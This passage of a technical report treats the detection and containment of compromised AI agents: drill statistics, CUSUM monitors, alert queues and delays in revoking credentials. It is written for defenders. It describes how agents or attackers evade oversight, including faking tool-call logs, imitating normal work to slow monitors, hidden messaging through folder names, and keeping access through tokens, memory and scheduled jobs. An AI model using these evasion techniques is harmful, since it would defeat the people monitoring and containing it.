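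A replay should also give the detector the records as they were at the time. Using Hugging Face's decoded log would give it an advantage it didn't have in July, when the traffic was in the logs but not readable, according to noze.

Recordings may also contain false entries. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, citing the independent investigation, reports that agents trying to hide their actions managed to fake their tool-call records in about 7% of attempts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs used by its graders and monitors. These reports may concern different records, but anyone preparing a replay should check the agent's log against a second source.

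OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer by replaying the July runs, but it doesn't give the position of the first action the reviewer would have flagged, which would have shown the delay.

### The attacker does not react

In a replay, the log continues unchanged after the alert. A real agent whose call fails may try another tool or credential, wait a day, or give up. A replay therefore can't show how much harm an alert would have prevented or whether the agent would have got around the response. It also can't show how the agent would have acted against a different detector, because the log contains only actions the agent chose under the old defences.

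Researchers can get closer by restarting the agent from a saved point. *RESCUE* does this with simulated robots to find out what would change if someone acted on an alarm. It first checked that 3,000 replays from saved points reproduced the recorded movements exactly. It then found that, in more than half of the cases it could compare, every monitor raised the alarm too late to rescue the task. An AI agent that writes out its reasoning is less predictable, as Jia and colleagues found, so a team would need to restart it several times from each point.

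A re-enactment uses live agents from the beginning. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident by giving agents tasks, half of which they could not finish, and a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Some agents asked for help on the board, much as OpenAI's had done. In a control that listed a software mirror instead of the board, none of 70 agents posted. Live agents can react to a defence, but this re-enactment covers only the decision that started the incident. A drill with a skilled red team is still the best way to see how an attacker responds to being noticed.

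### Why 59 drills

Suppose the target is a delay of at most one hour at the 95th percentile. If the defence misses this target, each random drill has less than a 95% chance of finishing within the hour. The chance that n independent drills all do so is then less than 0.95 to the power n. A team that wants 95% confidence has to make this chance at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

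So the team needs 59 drills, all within the hour. The same calculation works for other percentiles:

| Percentile that meets the target | Drills needed, all within target | Highest chance of passing if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50th (median) | 5 | 3.13% |
| 90th | 29 | 4.71% |
| 95th | 59 | 4.85% |
| 99th | 299 | 4.95% |

A drill that nobody detects counts as late. The team also has to set the number of drills in advance. If it starts over after every late drill, even a poor defence will eventually pass. With ten series of 59 drills, a defence that falls just short has a 39% chance of passing at least once. The team may decide beforehand to allow one late drill, but then it needs 93 drills.

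A defence can fail the test and still meet the target. A defence that is fast enough in 99% of cases has only a 55% chance of completing 59 drills without a late one.

Running 59 drills in a year takes a little more than one a week, and running 299 takes nearly six a week. A company with three real compromises a year would need almost 20 years to collect 59. Scripts can test the detector alone hundreds of times a day, but adding the percentiles of separate stages doesn't give the percentile of the total delay, so a claim about the whole delay requires drills that run until the page arrives. Drills can also continue to effective containment. Xiao and colleagues and *OpenSec* time that part for automated responders.

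OpenAI wants its new monitoring to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, a goal such drills could test. But the 30 minutes start only once a monitor has detected the activity. A drill timed from the unauthorised action would also measure the delay before detection.

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and resemble the cases the claim is about. Running one script 59 times in an afternoon tests only one case, under that afternoon's conditions. Even if Li and colleagues' 12 trials were independent, 12 detections out of 12 would only rule out a true detection rate below 78%. For a single attack class with three trials, the limit is 37%.

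### Are drills easier than real attacks?

Drill planners usually know what their detectors look for, and may plant compromises that the detectors are good at finding. If so, 59 successes are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against a real attacker. Running more drills doesn't fix this problem, but a team can reduce it and measure how large it is.

Testers can start by making each scenario harder in stages. In the easy version, the agent copies the whole decoy file in one call. In a harder version, it copies one record an hour, or makes several reasonable calls first, as in the rewritten attacks that Yang and colleagues found very effective. But more activity can make a compromise easier to find. The July intrusion left thousands of actions in the logs, while a drill in which the agent reads one file gives the detector only one chance to catch it.

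Teams should then report results separately for each scenario. In StepShield, the language model's alerts came within the three-step window in every flagged case of supply-chain attack, destructive action and resource hijacking. The share was 89% for hidden backdoors, 78% for data theft and 72% for gaining extra privileges. With about 18 cases of each type, a true rate of 85% could still produce a perfect score, but the differences are large enough that a single average would hide too much. If a team detects all of 50 easy drills in time and half of 10 hard ones, its overall rate is 92%. With equal numbers of each, it would be 75%.

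The best check on drill results is to compare them with real compromises, even if there are only a few. If drills put the 95th percentile at one hour, a real compromise should take longer than that at most one time in 20, and two independent ones should both take longer at most one time in 400. If both do, the drills are almost certainly too easy. The comparison leaves out compromises that nobody ever found, so it makes the drills look more realistic than they are.

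Real cases also supply scenarios for drills. OpenAI's agents passed messages to each other through the folder names of a package service, which few teams would have thought to test before July. Any company whose agents share such a service can now plant a harmless message there and time how long it takes someone to notice.

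## How the false-alarm limit sets the detection delay

A drill measures how long a detector takes to raise an alert, but a team can shorten that time by making the detector more sensitive. Suppose 10% of an agent's normal actions are unusual, such as opening a file unrelated to its task, and the share rises to 50% when the agent is compromised. A detector that flags every unusual action catches the compromise after two actions on average. But if it monitors 1,000 agents that each act every ten seconds, it checks 8.64 million actions a day and raises about 864,000 false alarms, which makes it unusable. The delays of two detectors can therefore be compared only when both have the same false-alarm rate.

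### CUSUM step by step

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. A stream of observations follows one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. The detector should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. The field grew out of factory quality control, where the control charts of the 1920s and 1930s compared each new measurement with a limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a chart ignores all earlier observations, which weakens detection most when the change is small.

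The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It keeps a running total W for each agent, starting at zero, and updates it after every action:

1. Give the action a score z = ln(f₁/f₀), where f₁ is the probability of such an action from a compromised agent and f₀ its probability from a normal one. Here an unusual action scores ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 and an ordinary one ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59.
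2. Add the score to the total.
3. If the total is now negative, set it to zero.
4. If the total has reached the threshold a, raise an alarm.

In symbols, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + zₙ). In the example below the compromise begins with action 6 and the threshold is 5.

| Action | Type | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | Unusual | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 1.02 |
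| 4 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 0 |
| 6 | Unusual | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 7 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 8 | Unusual | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 9 | Unusual | +1.61 | 4.24 |
| 10 | Ordinary | −0.59 | 3.65 |
| 11 | Unusual | +1.61 | 5.26, alarm |

Without the reset in step 3, months of good behaviour would push the total far below zero, and after a compromise it would have to climb back before anyone noticed. The last reset also gives an estimate of when the compromise began, here just after action 5. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to find where an attacker's text starts within a prompt. An investigator could use the same rule to narrow down t2.

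### Why the delay is about ln(γ)/I

Let γ be the mean number of actions between false alarms, and let I be the average score of a compromised agent's actions. In the example, I = 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information each action gives about whether the agent is compromised.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how the two are related. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, retrace his argument. Start a fresh sum at some action of a normal agent, with no resets. The probability that it ever reaches a is at most e⁻ᵃ. CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a sum at every action and raising an alarm when any of them gets there. Lorden proved that the mean time to a false alarm is then at least eᵃ actions, so a threshold of ln γ is high enough. After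 a compromise the total rises by I per action on average, and it needs about

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

actions to reach the threshold. Lorden also proved that no other detector can do better by more than a margin that becomes negligible, relative to the delay, as γ grows. Fifteen years later Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed that qualification and showed that Page's rule is exactly optimal.

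Both results concern the worst-case mean delay. For CUSUM, the worst case is a compromise that begins when the total is at zero. Xie and colleagues note that this delay equals the mean delay when the compromise begins with the first action, so a team can measure it by starting each test compromise on a fresh detector.

For the 1,000 agents, with a separate total for each, the formula gives these delays:

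| γ | False alarms | Delay at I = 0.5 | Delay at I = 0.05 | Delay at I = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,640 a day | 14 actions, 2.3 min | 138 actions, 23 min | 691 actions, 1 h 55 min |
| 1 million | About 9 a day | 28 actions, 4.6 min | 276 actions, 46 min | 1,382 actions, 3 h 50 min |
| 60 million | 1 a week | 36 actions, 6 min | 358 actions, 1 h | 1,792 actions, 5 h |

The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so at I = 0.5, going from nine false alarms a day to one a week adds only eight actions to the delay. For the same reason, lowering the threshold enough to halve the delay from 28 actions to 14 produces a thousand times as many false alarms. Doubling I also halves the delay but adds no false alarms, so a team that wants faster detection should usually look for more informative data before lowering the threshold.

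The formula can also give the false-alarm rate that follows from a required delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, fixes the required delay and minimises false alarms. A team that requires a delay of 20 actions at I = 0.5 has γ = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and can expect about 390 false alarms a day.

All these delays are means. In the example with 10% and 50% unusual actions and γ of one million, the mean delay is 27 actions, and the 95th percentile is near 50 by a rough calculation.

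### Dependent actions

An agent's actions depend on the ones before them, but the formula assumes they are independent. With a threshold of 13.8 (γ of one million), nine unusual actions in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. If actions were independent, the chance of a normal agent producing nine in a row from any given action would be one in a billion. But a monthly job that opens hundreds of old files produces them every time, on every agent that runs it.

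The remedy is to score each action by its probability given the previous ones. Once an archive job has started, another old file is expected, so its score should be close to zero. Xie and colleagues describe how the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent actions like these. The delay is still about ln(γ)/I, provided the average score after the change converges to a positive constant I. It is hard to build a model of normal work that is good enough to supply these probabilities.

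Normal behaviour also changes when an operator switches models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried to detect drift in long dialogues, with no attacker involved. Its CUSUM rule, developed on GPT-4o-mini, caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues, respectively. The samples are small, but these results are a good reason to measure γ again after every change of model. The monitor also needed 40 turns of data before it could raise any alarm, so it would have detected the first change, at turn 34, at least six turns late whatever the threshold.

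### An attacker who imitates normal work

Suppose the attacker knows about the detector and limits unusual actions to 20% of the total. Even with a detector tuned to that rate, I falls from 0.51 to 0.044. At a γ of one million, the delay rises from 27 actions to about 310. The attacker takes unusual actions less often but completes about 62 of them before the alarm, instead of 14.

The delay is much longer if the detector is still tuned to 50%. The compromised agent's average score is then 0.2 × 1.61 − 0.8 × 0.59 = −0.15, so the total tends to fall, and the alarm sounds only when a long enough run of unusual actions occurs by chance. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that the delay then grows as a power of the false-alarm interval rather than as its logarithm, and corrects an earlier proof that the delay was infinite. In this example the exponent is about one third and the delay is roughly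 3,000 actions, or more than eight hours. Cutting false alarms from nine a day to one a week would roughly quadruple the delay, whereas with the right tuning it would add 30%.

A team can cover different possible attacks by running several totals per agent, each tuned to a different attack. Ten totals raise at most about ten times as many false alarms as one. Raising γ tenfold for each total offsets this but adds ln(10)/I to the detection delay, or about five actions at I = 0.5. Xie and colleagues describe a more general version, the generalised likelihood ratio, which searches over all the attack parameters at once but usually takes more computation.

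None of this works against an attacker whose actions look exactly like normal work, because then I is zero. *Trivium* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect changes in an agent's environment, states that its delay bound holds only for changes with I above some positive minimum. To detect such an attacker, the defender has to record something harder to imitate, perhaps the address that receives the data.

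### Sequential tests on language-model agents

Several recent systems apply these methods to language models, but they control different kinds of error, and their thresholds don't translate directly into γ.

*SafeDream* (2026) looks for attacks spread over many turns of a conversation. A model rates the risk of each turn, and the system converts the rating to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a CUSUM total. Because the system subtracts exactly the average, the total has no tendency to fall during normal work and drifts up by chance. Doubling the threshold then makes the time between false alarms only about four times longer, whereas with proper likelihood scores it would square that time. This hardly matters in a short conversation, but a team that monitors an agent around the clock should subtract more than the average.

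*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its monitors only to healthy runs, so it doesn't require knowing the attack in advance. The monitors add up the "surprise" of each new step. The system targets ordinary failures, and the researchers tested it on four kinds that they injected. An attacker may deliberately avoid surprising steps.

Other work controls the probability of a false alarm per run. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a verifier's scores for an agent's steps to test, after each step, whether the run will fail. It computes the ratio of the scores' probability in a failing run to their probability in a successful one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that raising an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α keeps the chance of any false alarm during a successful run at or below α, however long the run lasts. A threshold calibrated on held-out successful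 runs can react faster, but its guarantee could fail if the calibration sample happens to be unrepresentative. *Learn then Bet* (2026) builds the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections into the monitor's training.

If the 1,000 agents take 100 actions per run, they complete 86,400 runs a day, so even an α of 1% produces 864 daily false alarms. Matching the nine a day above would take an α of 0.01%.

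A per-run test can also be slow when a compromise starts halfway through a run. Suppose the test assumes that a bad run is bad from its first step. With the scores from the earlier example, 50 normal actions lower the logarithm of the ratio by about 18. The threshold for an α of 0.01% is 9.2, so the compromised agent needs about 54 more actions to reach it, but only 50 remain in the run. CUSUM's reset prevents this. Without the reset, the designers have to estimate the ratio from data that includes runs that go wrong partway through.

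### Periodic audits

Suppose a team checks each agent every δ minutes, and each check independently catches an ongoing compromise with probability s. The probability that the kth check is the first to catch it is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹s, a geometric distribution with mean 1/s, so the mean delay is δ/s.

With a check every 10 minutes and s = 0.2, the mean detection delay is 50 minutes and the median is 40. After 13 checks, 5.5% of compromises are still undetected, and after 14 checks, 4.4%, so the 95th percentile is 140 minutes. These figures assume that the compromise starts just after a check. If it starts at a random time between checks, the mean falls to 45 minutes.

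Audits produce false alarms too. Checking 1,000 agents every ten minutes means 144,000 checks a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check gives 144 false alarms a day.

Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, derive the same formula for a related problem. They study SAGA, a governance system in which a central registry decides which agents may contact each other, and ask how users would notice that the registry itself had been compromised. Their auditor poses as an ordinary user and makes requests with known correct answers. For instance, it registers an agent, revokes it and tries to reach it again. If the registry misbehaves on a share α of requests (not the α of the previous section), a check notices misbehaviour with probability q, and each cycle has m checks, then

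s = 1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ

The test used a registry that corrupted 30% of requests and an audit every 15 seconds with three effective checks. These settings give s = 0.66 and a mean delay of 23 seconds. The number of detections over a minute matched the prediction of about 3.6.

An attacker can respond by acting rarely. With four checks every 15 seconds, a registry that wants a 90% chance of going undetected for one minute must keep α, the share of requests it corrupts, below about 0.7%. Laws and colleagues consider this a tight constraint, and it is for an attacker who wants to disrupt everyone. But a registry handling 1,000 requests a minute could still corrupt six, and one may be enough to let a hostile agent through. The model also assumes that a registry that can't recognise the auditor will treat it like any other user. An attacker targeting a single victim would leave all other users alone,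 including the auditor, so the audits would never detect the attack.

The geometric model also fails if some compromises are harder to catch than others. Suppose s is 0.35 for half of the compromises and 0.05 for the other half. The average is still 0.2, but the mean delay is 114 minutes instead of 50, and the 95th percentile is 450 minutes instead of 140. A team that estimates s from a mixed set of drills and puts the average into the formula will greatly underestimate how long the slow cases take.

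Laws and colleagues also built a passive monitor that flags any request without a matching database change within a time window W. If W is too short, the monitor flags requests that are merely slow. They modeled normal delays with a log-normal distribution and set W so that only a small, chosen share of delays would exceed it. For a link between the US coasts, W was 100 milliseconds. The monitor detected every injected attack after a short delay. Teams face the same choice when they decide how long to wait for late log records.

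### The alert queue

A person has to respond to each alarm unless a program does so automatically, and the time spent waiting for that person counts towards the detection delay. An automatic response avoids this wait but risks shutting down a healthy agent by mistake.

Suppose one analyst works through the alerts in order, day and night, and needs ten minutes for each on average. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

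mean wait = mean review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the analyst's time that reviews take up. Random arrivals are a fair assumption for CUSUM, because the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, according to Xie and colleagues. For the 1,000 agents at I = 0.5, the figures are:

| γ | False alarms a day | Time to alarm | Mean wait | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 173 | 3.6 min | Grows without limit | – |
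| 75,000 | 115 | 3.7 min | 40 min | 44 min |
| 120,000 | 72 | 3.9 min | 10 min | 14 min |
| 1 million | 9 | 4.6 min | 0.6 min | 5.2 min |
| 60 million | 0.14 | 6.0 min | Almost 0 | 6.0 min |

Lowering γ from one million to 75,000 makes the detector 52 seconds faster but the whole process 39 minutes slower. Beyond 144 alarms a day, the analyst never catches up. The best setting here is close to two million, but any value from one million to 60 million adds less than a minute. A team that is unsure of its figures should therefore err toward too few false alarms. If the analyst works only eight hours a day, alerts also pile up overnight, and the true one may be among them.

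False alarms affect the analyst's judgement as well as the waiting time. If a real compromise happens once in 100 days and there are nine false alarms a day, the real alert is one of about 900. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time. At one false alarm a week, the real alert is one of about 15.

Sorting the alarm queue by each agent's current CUSUM total, instead of by arrival time, can also help. The total keeps changing after the alarm unless someone stops updating it. Ten minutes later, a compromised agent that acts every ten seconds has added about 30 to its total, while a normal agent's total has usually fallen back close to zero, so the real compromise would move to the top. If an attacker stops after a few actions, that alarm would sink to the bottom with the false ones, so the analyst still has to read the alarms there eventually.

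## Measuring containment until access has ended

Once an analyst has found the real alert in the queue, responders can stop the agent in several ways, but each closes only some of the paths through which it can act.

| Action | What it stops | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | New decisions by that copy | Its tokens, jobs it has already queued, other copies |
| End its process | That copy for good | Scheduled jobs, detached programs, a supervisor program that restarts the agent |
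| Revoke its credentials | New logins and renewals | Access tokens already issued, accounts and keys the agent created |
| Cut its network | Traffic from that machine | Stolen credentials in use elsewhere, cloud jobs already running |
| Disable its tools | Calls through the tool gateway | Direct calls to the service behind the tool |
| Withdraw the model | Every agent that runs on it | Scripts, tokens, and agents that run on another model |

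Instructions the agent wrote into its memory, a shared file or a message board can survive all six actions, and the next agent to read them may continue the compromised agent's work. Podala Narasimha recommends recording the source of everything an agent stores, and using memory that responders can roll back to an earlier point.

The same framework combines several of these actions in one rehearsed kill switch. It revokes the agent's identity, scales the agent down to zero copies, cuts its network access and ends its sessions at the tool gateway. Everything the agent does in that design has to pass through a checkpoint, so revoking its identity should stop it even if its process keeps running, unless there is even one path around the checkpoints.

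### Why revoked credentials keep working

An agent usually connects to a service with an access token, which expires after a fixed time, and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get new ones. In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, an administrator can disable the agent's account and revoke its refresh tokens, which stops renewals. But a service that receives an access token normally checks only the token's signature and contents, not the account's status in Entra. The token therefore works until it expires, which Microsoft says is after one hour by default. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post by testers at the security company ERNW, puts the delay between revocation and loss of access at up to 90 minutes.

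Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, or CAE. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, Entra notifies participating services, which refuse the account's unexpired tokens. Microsoft aims for near real-time response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. The testers triggered each type of event three times on four services and tried the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, an interface to many Microsoft services, took a few seconds to refuse it in one run and several minutes in another after the same type of event.

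CAE also covers few services, only 33 of the 740 whose tokens the testers could inspect. They found no sign of support in Azure Storage, Azure Key Vault (which holds secrets) or Azure Resource Manager (which controls cloud machines), and an agent that manages infrastructure may use all three. The program that requests a token also chooses whether CAE applies to it, so a thief with the refresh token can request an access token without CAE. CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours, which makes them worse than ordinary ones if no event triggers a refusal. Seven of the 33 services issued such long-lived tokens.

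In Amazon's cloud, by contrast, nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS checks their permissions at every use, so a new rule that denies everything also applies to old credentials. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that such a change may not take effect for a few minutes. It adds that removing a permission may not be enough, because a storage bucket can have its own policy that grants the agent access, and only an explicit denial overrides that policy.

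AWS offers a button that cuts off every current session of a role, the set of permissions an agent takes on when it starts work. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the resulting rule covers sessions that began before the click or up to about 30 seconds after it, to allow time for the rule to spread, but not later ones. An agent that still has the right to take on the role could get working credentials again after half a minute, so responders also have to remove that right.

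In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured how long deleted keys kept working. In each of ten trials, he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Google tells users in its console that a deleted key no longer works. It first declined to fix the delay but reopened the report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026, so keys may now stop working sooner.

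Leon works for a security vendor, but anyone with a Google account can repeat the test. By the same calculation that gave 59 drills for the 95th percentile, ten trials support only the claim that at least 74% of deletions take effect within the longest time seen. Leon's advice to allow 30 minutes is sensible, but some deletions may take longer.

| Credential and change | Delay until access ends | Basis |
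|---|---|---|
| Entra access token without CAE, account disabled | Up to 60 to 90 min | Microsoft's default lifetime; Insinuator |
| Entra token with CAE, account disabled | Up to 15 min | Microsoft's documentation |
| The same on SharePoint or Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 s | Insinuator's tests |
| Entra policy or group membership changed | Up to one day | Microsoft's documentation |
| AWS role, deny rule added | May take a few minutes | AWS's documentation |
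| Google API key deleted | 8 to 23 min | Leon's tests |
| Newer Gemini API key deleted | About 1 min | Leon's tests |
| Google service account key deleted | About 5 s | Leon's tests |

A responder could easily overlook the one-day delay and assume that removing a compromised agent from a privileged group is enough to contain it. Microsoft recommends also revoking the account's sessions when such a change has to take effect immediately.

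### A token nobody can revoke

In the payroll example, detection came at 14:16:20, the engineer issued her command at 14:21:20, and the credential stopped working 40 seconds later. If the agent had instead held a 60-minute access token that nobody could revoke, and her command had only stopped renewals, the token would have kept working until it expired.

If the agent got the token at 13:41:20, the token expires at 14:41:20 and the containment latency is 25 minutes. If the agent renewed the token one second before the command, the new one works until 15:21:19 and the latency is almost 65 minutes. In the second case, at one call every two seconds, the agent makes about 1,800 calls after the engineer has done everything she could.

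If an agent renews its one-hour token only on expiry, cutting off renewal at a random moment leaves it with access for another 30 minutes on average, and 57 minutes at the 95th percentile. An attacker who holds the refresh token can renew every minute and always have at least 59 minutes left, so a team should plan for the full hour. That hour starts when the identity provider stops issuing tokens, which may be slightly later than when the team gives the command to stop.

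Shorter-lived tokens would reduce the wait, but Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. When responders can't shorten a token's lifetime, they need another way to cut off access, such as blocking the agent's network address at the service.

### The slowest path sets the time

Copies of the agent make the wait longer. If ten copies hold 60-minute tokens of random ages, the average token has 30 minutes left, but the last of the ten expires after 55 minutes on average. Containment ends only when the last path closes. If path i closes after time Tᵢ, then

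containment latency = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The average closing time can be far below the containment latency, which is the time until the last access path closes. If nine paths close in one minute and the tenth takes an hour, the mean is 6.9 minutes and the containment latency is 60 minutes.

Suppose a compromised agent has ten independent paths, and responders close each within 5 minutes with a probability of 0.95. The probability that all ten are closed by then is

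0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A team that closes 95% of paths within its five-minute target contains only 60% of ten-path compromises in that time. With 20 paths, the figure is 36%. To contain 95% of ten-path compromises within five minutes, the team would have to close about 99.5% of paths in time.

Real paths are rarely independent. If one slow identity provider delays all ten at once, they are all late in the same incidents, and the team contains 95% of compromises in time. At the other extreme, if no two paths are ever late in the same incident, the figure drops to 50%. A team therefore can't calculate its containment latency from separate statistics on each path and has to record how long the slowest path took in every incident.

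Closing access paths in parallel also shortens containment. An engineer who closes ten paths one after another, at two minutes each, needs 20 minutes, while a script that starts all ten together finishes when the slowest one does. AWS's *Revoke user access* assumes that a company has prepared its deny-all rule in advance, and recommends automating every step.

Responders should first close the access paths that an agent could use to create new ones. Leon cites work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys kept working for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. The security company Rapid7 recommends denying all actions to every compromised account, replacing its credentials and removing accounts that nobody recognises. Responders have to search for unknown accounts after the denial takes effect, or the agent could create another one after the search.

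### How to verify that access has ended

If responders don't know about an access path, the record has no closing time for it, so the calculated maximum could be too low. Verification therefore includes searching for unknown paths as well as testing the known ones.

1. Repeat the forbidden action with the old credential. In the payroll case, the test would try to read a decoy file in the same storage. The same machine should also try with a valid credential, because a broken network connection would make every test look like a success.
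2. Test each path separately, from more than one place. Leon found that requests from a machine in Asia failed more often after a deletion than requests from the United States or Europe.
3. Search the logs, above all the provider's, for later actions by the agent's accounts, its copies and anything it created.
4. Keep watching for a period set in advance.
5. Reopen the clock if activity returns.

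One refused request is weak evidence that access has ended when a deletion reaches servers at different times. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one of Leon's trials and only 5% in another. At a 5% success rate, a single test call would be refused 19 times out of 20. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 5% requires 59 refusals in a row, or about 15 seconds of testing at four requests a second. This calculation assumes that the calls reach servers more or less at random. Insinuator's testers stopped at the first refusal, so their times may be too short wherever other servers were still accepting requests.

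The watch has to last long enough for anything the agent left behind to run and appear in the logs. If the agent could schedule a daily job and the slowest relevant log arrives two hours late, the watch should last at least 26 hours. This time does not count toward containment latency. If no further activity appears, effective containment is the moment the last access path closed, which should be marked as provisional in the record until the watch ends.

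Suppose the payroll agent had scheduled a job under another account. The job copies the payroll file again at 02:00, and responders delete the job and the account at 02:30. The containment latency is then 12 h 13 min 40 s instead of 5 min 40 s. The hours in which the job did nothing count because the attacker's access existed throughout. If the attacker had come back through an unrelated flaw, that would be a new compromise with its own record.

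### AIR's three clocks

The fastest published containment times come from automated systems. Xiao and colleagues tested their system, AIR, on three kinds of agent powered by GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that controls a simulated household robot, and one that operates a browser. They gave the agents hazardous tasks from existing benchmarks and counted an incident only if the agent carried out the harmful action.

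After a tool call that matches a rule, the agent checks whether an incident has occurred. Under one rule, it checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent carries out the rule's remedy, which is to delete the copy and look for others. It then abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans, a step Xiao and colleagues call eradication.

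| | Code | Household | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 6.9 s | 8.6 s | 11.7 s |
| Response (containment and recovery) | 10.5 s | 22.2 s | 25.9 s |
| Eradication | 49.3 s | 94.0 s | 36.3 s |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents with a successful response | 122 | 134 | 43 |

AIR's check and response together take 17 to 38 seconds. AIR runs between two steps of the agent, so the agent's task is paused during that time. Containment latency should not include eradication, because eradication protects future runs.

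Incidents without a successful response are at least as informative as the containment times. For 445 of the 567 code incidents, Xiao and colleagues list no response because the harm was irreversible, for example when the agent had posted a sensitive file online. Nine household incidents and four browser incidents ended without a successful response, and AIR had not detected three of the browser incidents. The published 97.7% success rate for the browser agent leaves out those three, and including them lowers it to 91%.

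When the agent had to work out its own remedy instead of using a written one, the household success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the average response time rose from 22 to 29 seconds. This supports preparing containment steps before an incident, for both agents and human responders.

AIR relies on the agent under suspicion to carry out both the check and the remedy, a weakness that a timing table can't show. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning. An attacker who controls that reasoning could presumably make the agent pass its own check. AIR's remedies also repair the agent's surroundings, and deleting a copy of a file doesn't establish whether a stolen token still works.

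### PocketAgents' blocks and failures

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) gave the job to separate defending agents. Their attacker imitated the DarkSide ransomware group in a small simulated company network. It spread from machine to machine, opened a command channel to a server it controlled, and copied files out. An alert started one of two agents, which looked for either the command channel or the outgoing data. The agent read a limited set of logs and wrote a report in a fixed format. An ordinary program blocked the attacker's address only after checking the report's format and the requested action.

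Thirteen of 18 trials ended with the attack contained on the first machine and no files stolen. The agent that looked for the command channel had the attacker's address blocked in eight of nine trials, after 26 to 62 seconds. The agent that looked for outgoing data did so in five of nine, after 31 to 76 seconds.

These times start with the first prompt to the defending agent. They leave out the time the attack went unnoticed and the time between the alert and the prompt, so they are slightly shorter than the containment latency. The attacker also used a single fixed server, so closing one path was enough to end its access, but a real intruder may have a second server ready.

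In each of the five failures, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. In one, the defending agent decided that it had not confirmed any malware. In the other four, the agent's final answer lacked the required report, so the program did nothing. One of those agents had written eight reports earlier but didn't include one in its last message. Rejecting its answer was reasonable, since the agent might have changed its mind about the earlier reports.

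The mean of 45.2 seconds covers only the 13 blocks, because the failures have no block time. If the failures are sorted after the blocks as "not contained", the 75th percentile of all 18 trials is "not contained". Barbieri and colleagues had planned another 18 trials with three other models, but excluded them because the model providers rejected the requests over outdated model names or an unsupported setting. Excluding them is fair in a study of how agents decide, but for a company that relies on such a defence, a rejected request is a failure to contain, and a drill would reveal it.

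### Automatic or human-approved containment

The uncontained attacks finished quickly. With the weakest defending agent, the whole run, including the theft of the files, took an average of 224 seconds. An engineer who needs five minutes to answer a page and read the evidence would have been too late every time.

In the payroll case, an automatic response could have acted on the alert at 14:10:00. If it took the same 40 seconds to work, the exposure time would have been 10 minutes 40 seconds instead of 22 minutes, and the agent would have made about 320 calls instead of 660. Most of the time saved would come from skipping the analyst's review, which was also the only protection against a false alarm.

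Responding to a false alarm can seriously disrupt legitimate work. AWS warns that revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone who uses the role and may cause them to lose unsaved work. Barbieri and colleagues note that blocking an address can interrupt shared services. In one of their trials, the same address carried ordinary monitoring traffic on one port and the attacker's commands on another, so the block had to specify the port. They ran no trials without an attack, so their results don't show how often their agents would block something harmless. Xiao and colleagues ran 85 safe tasks with no false alarms, though the agents failed to complete 32 of them for other reasons. Checking the rules made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

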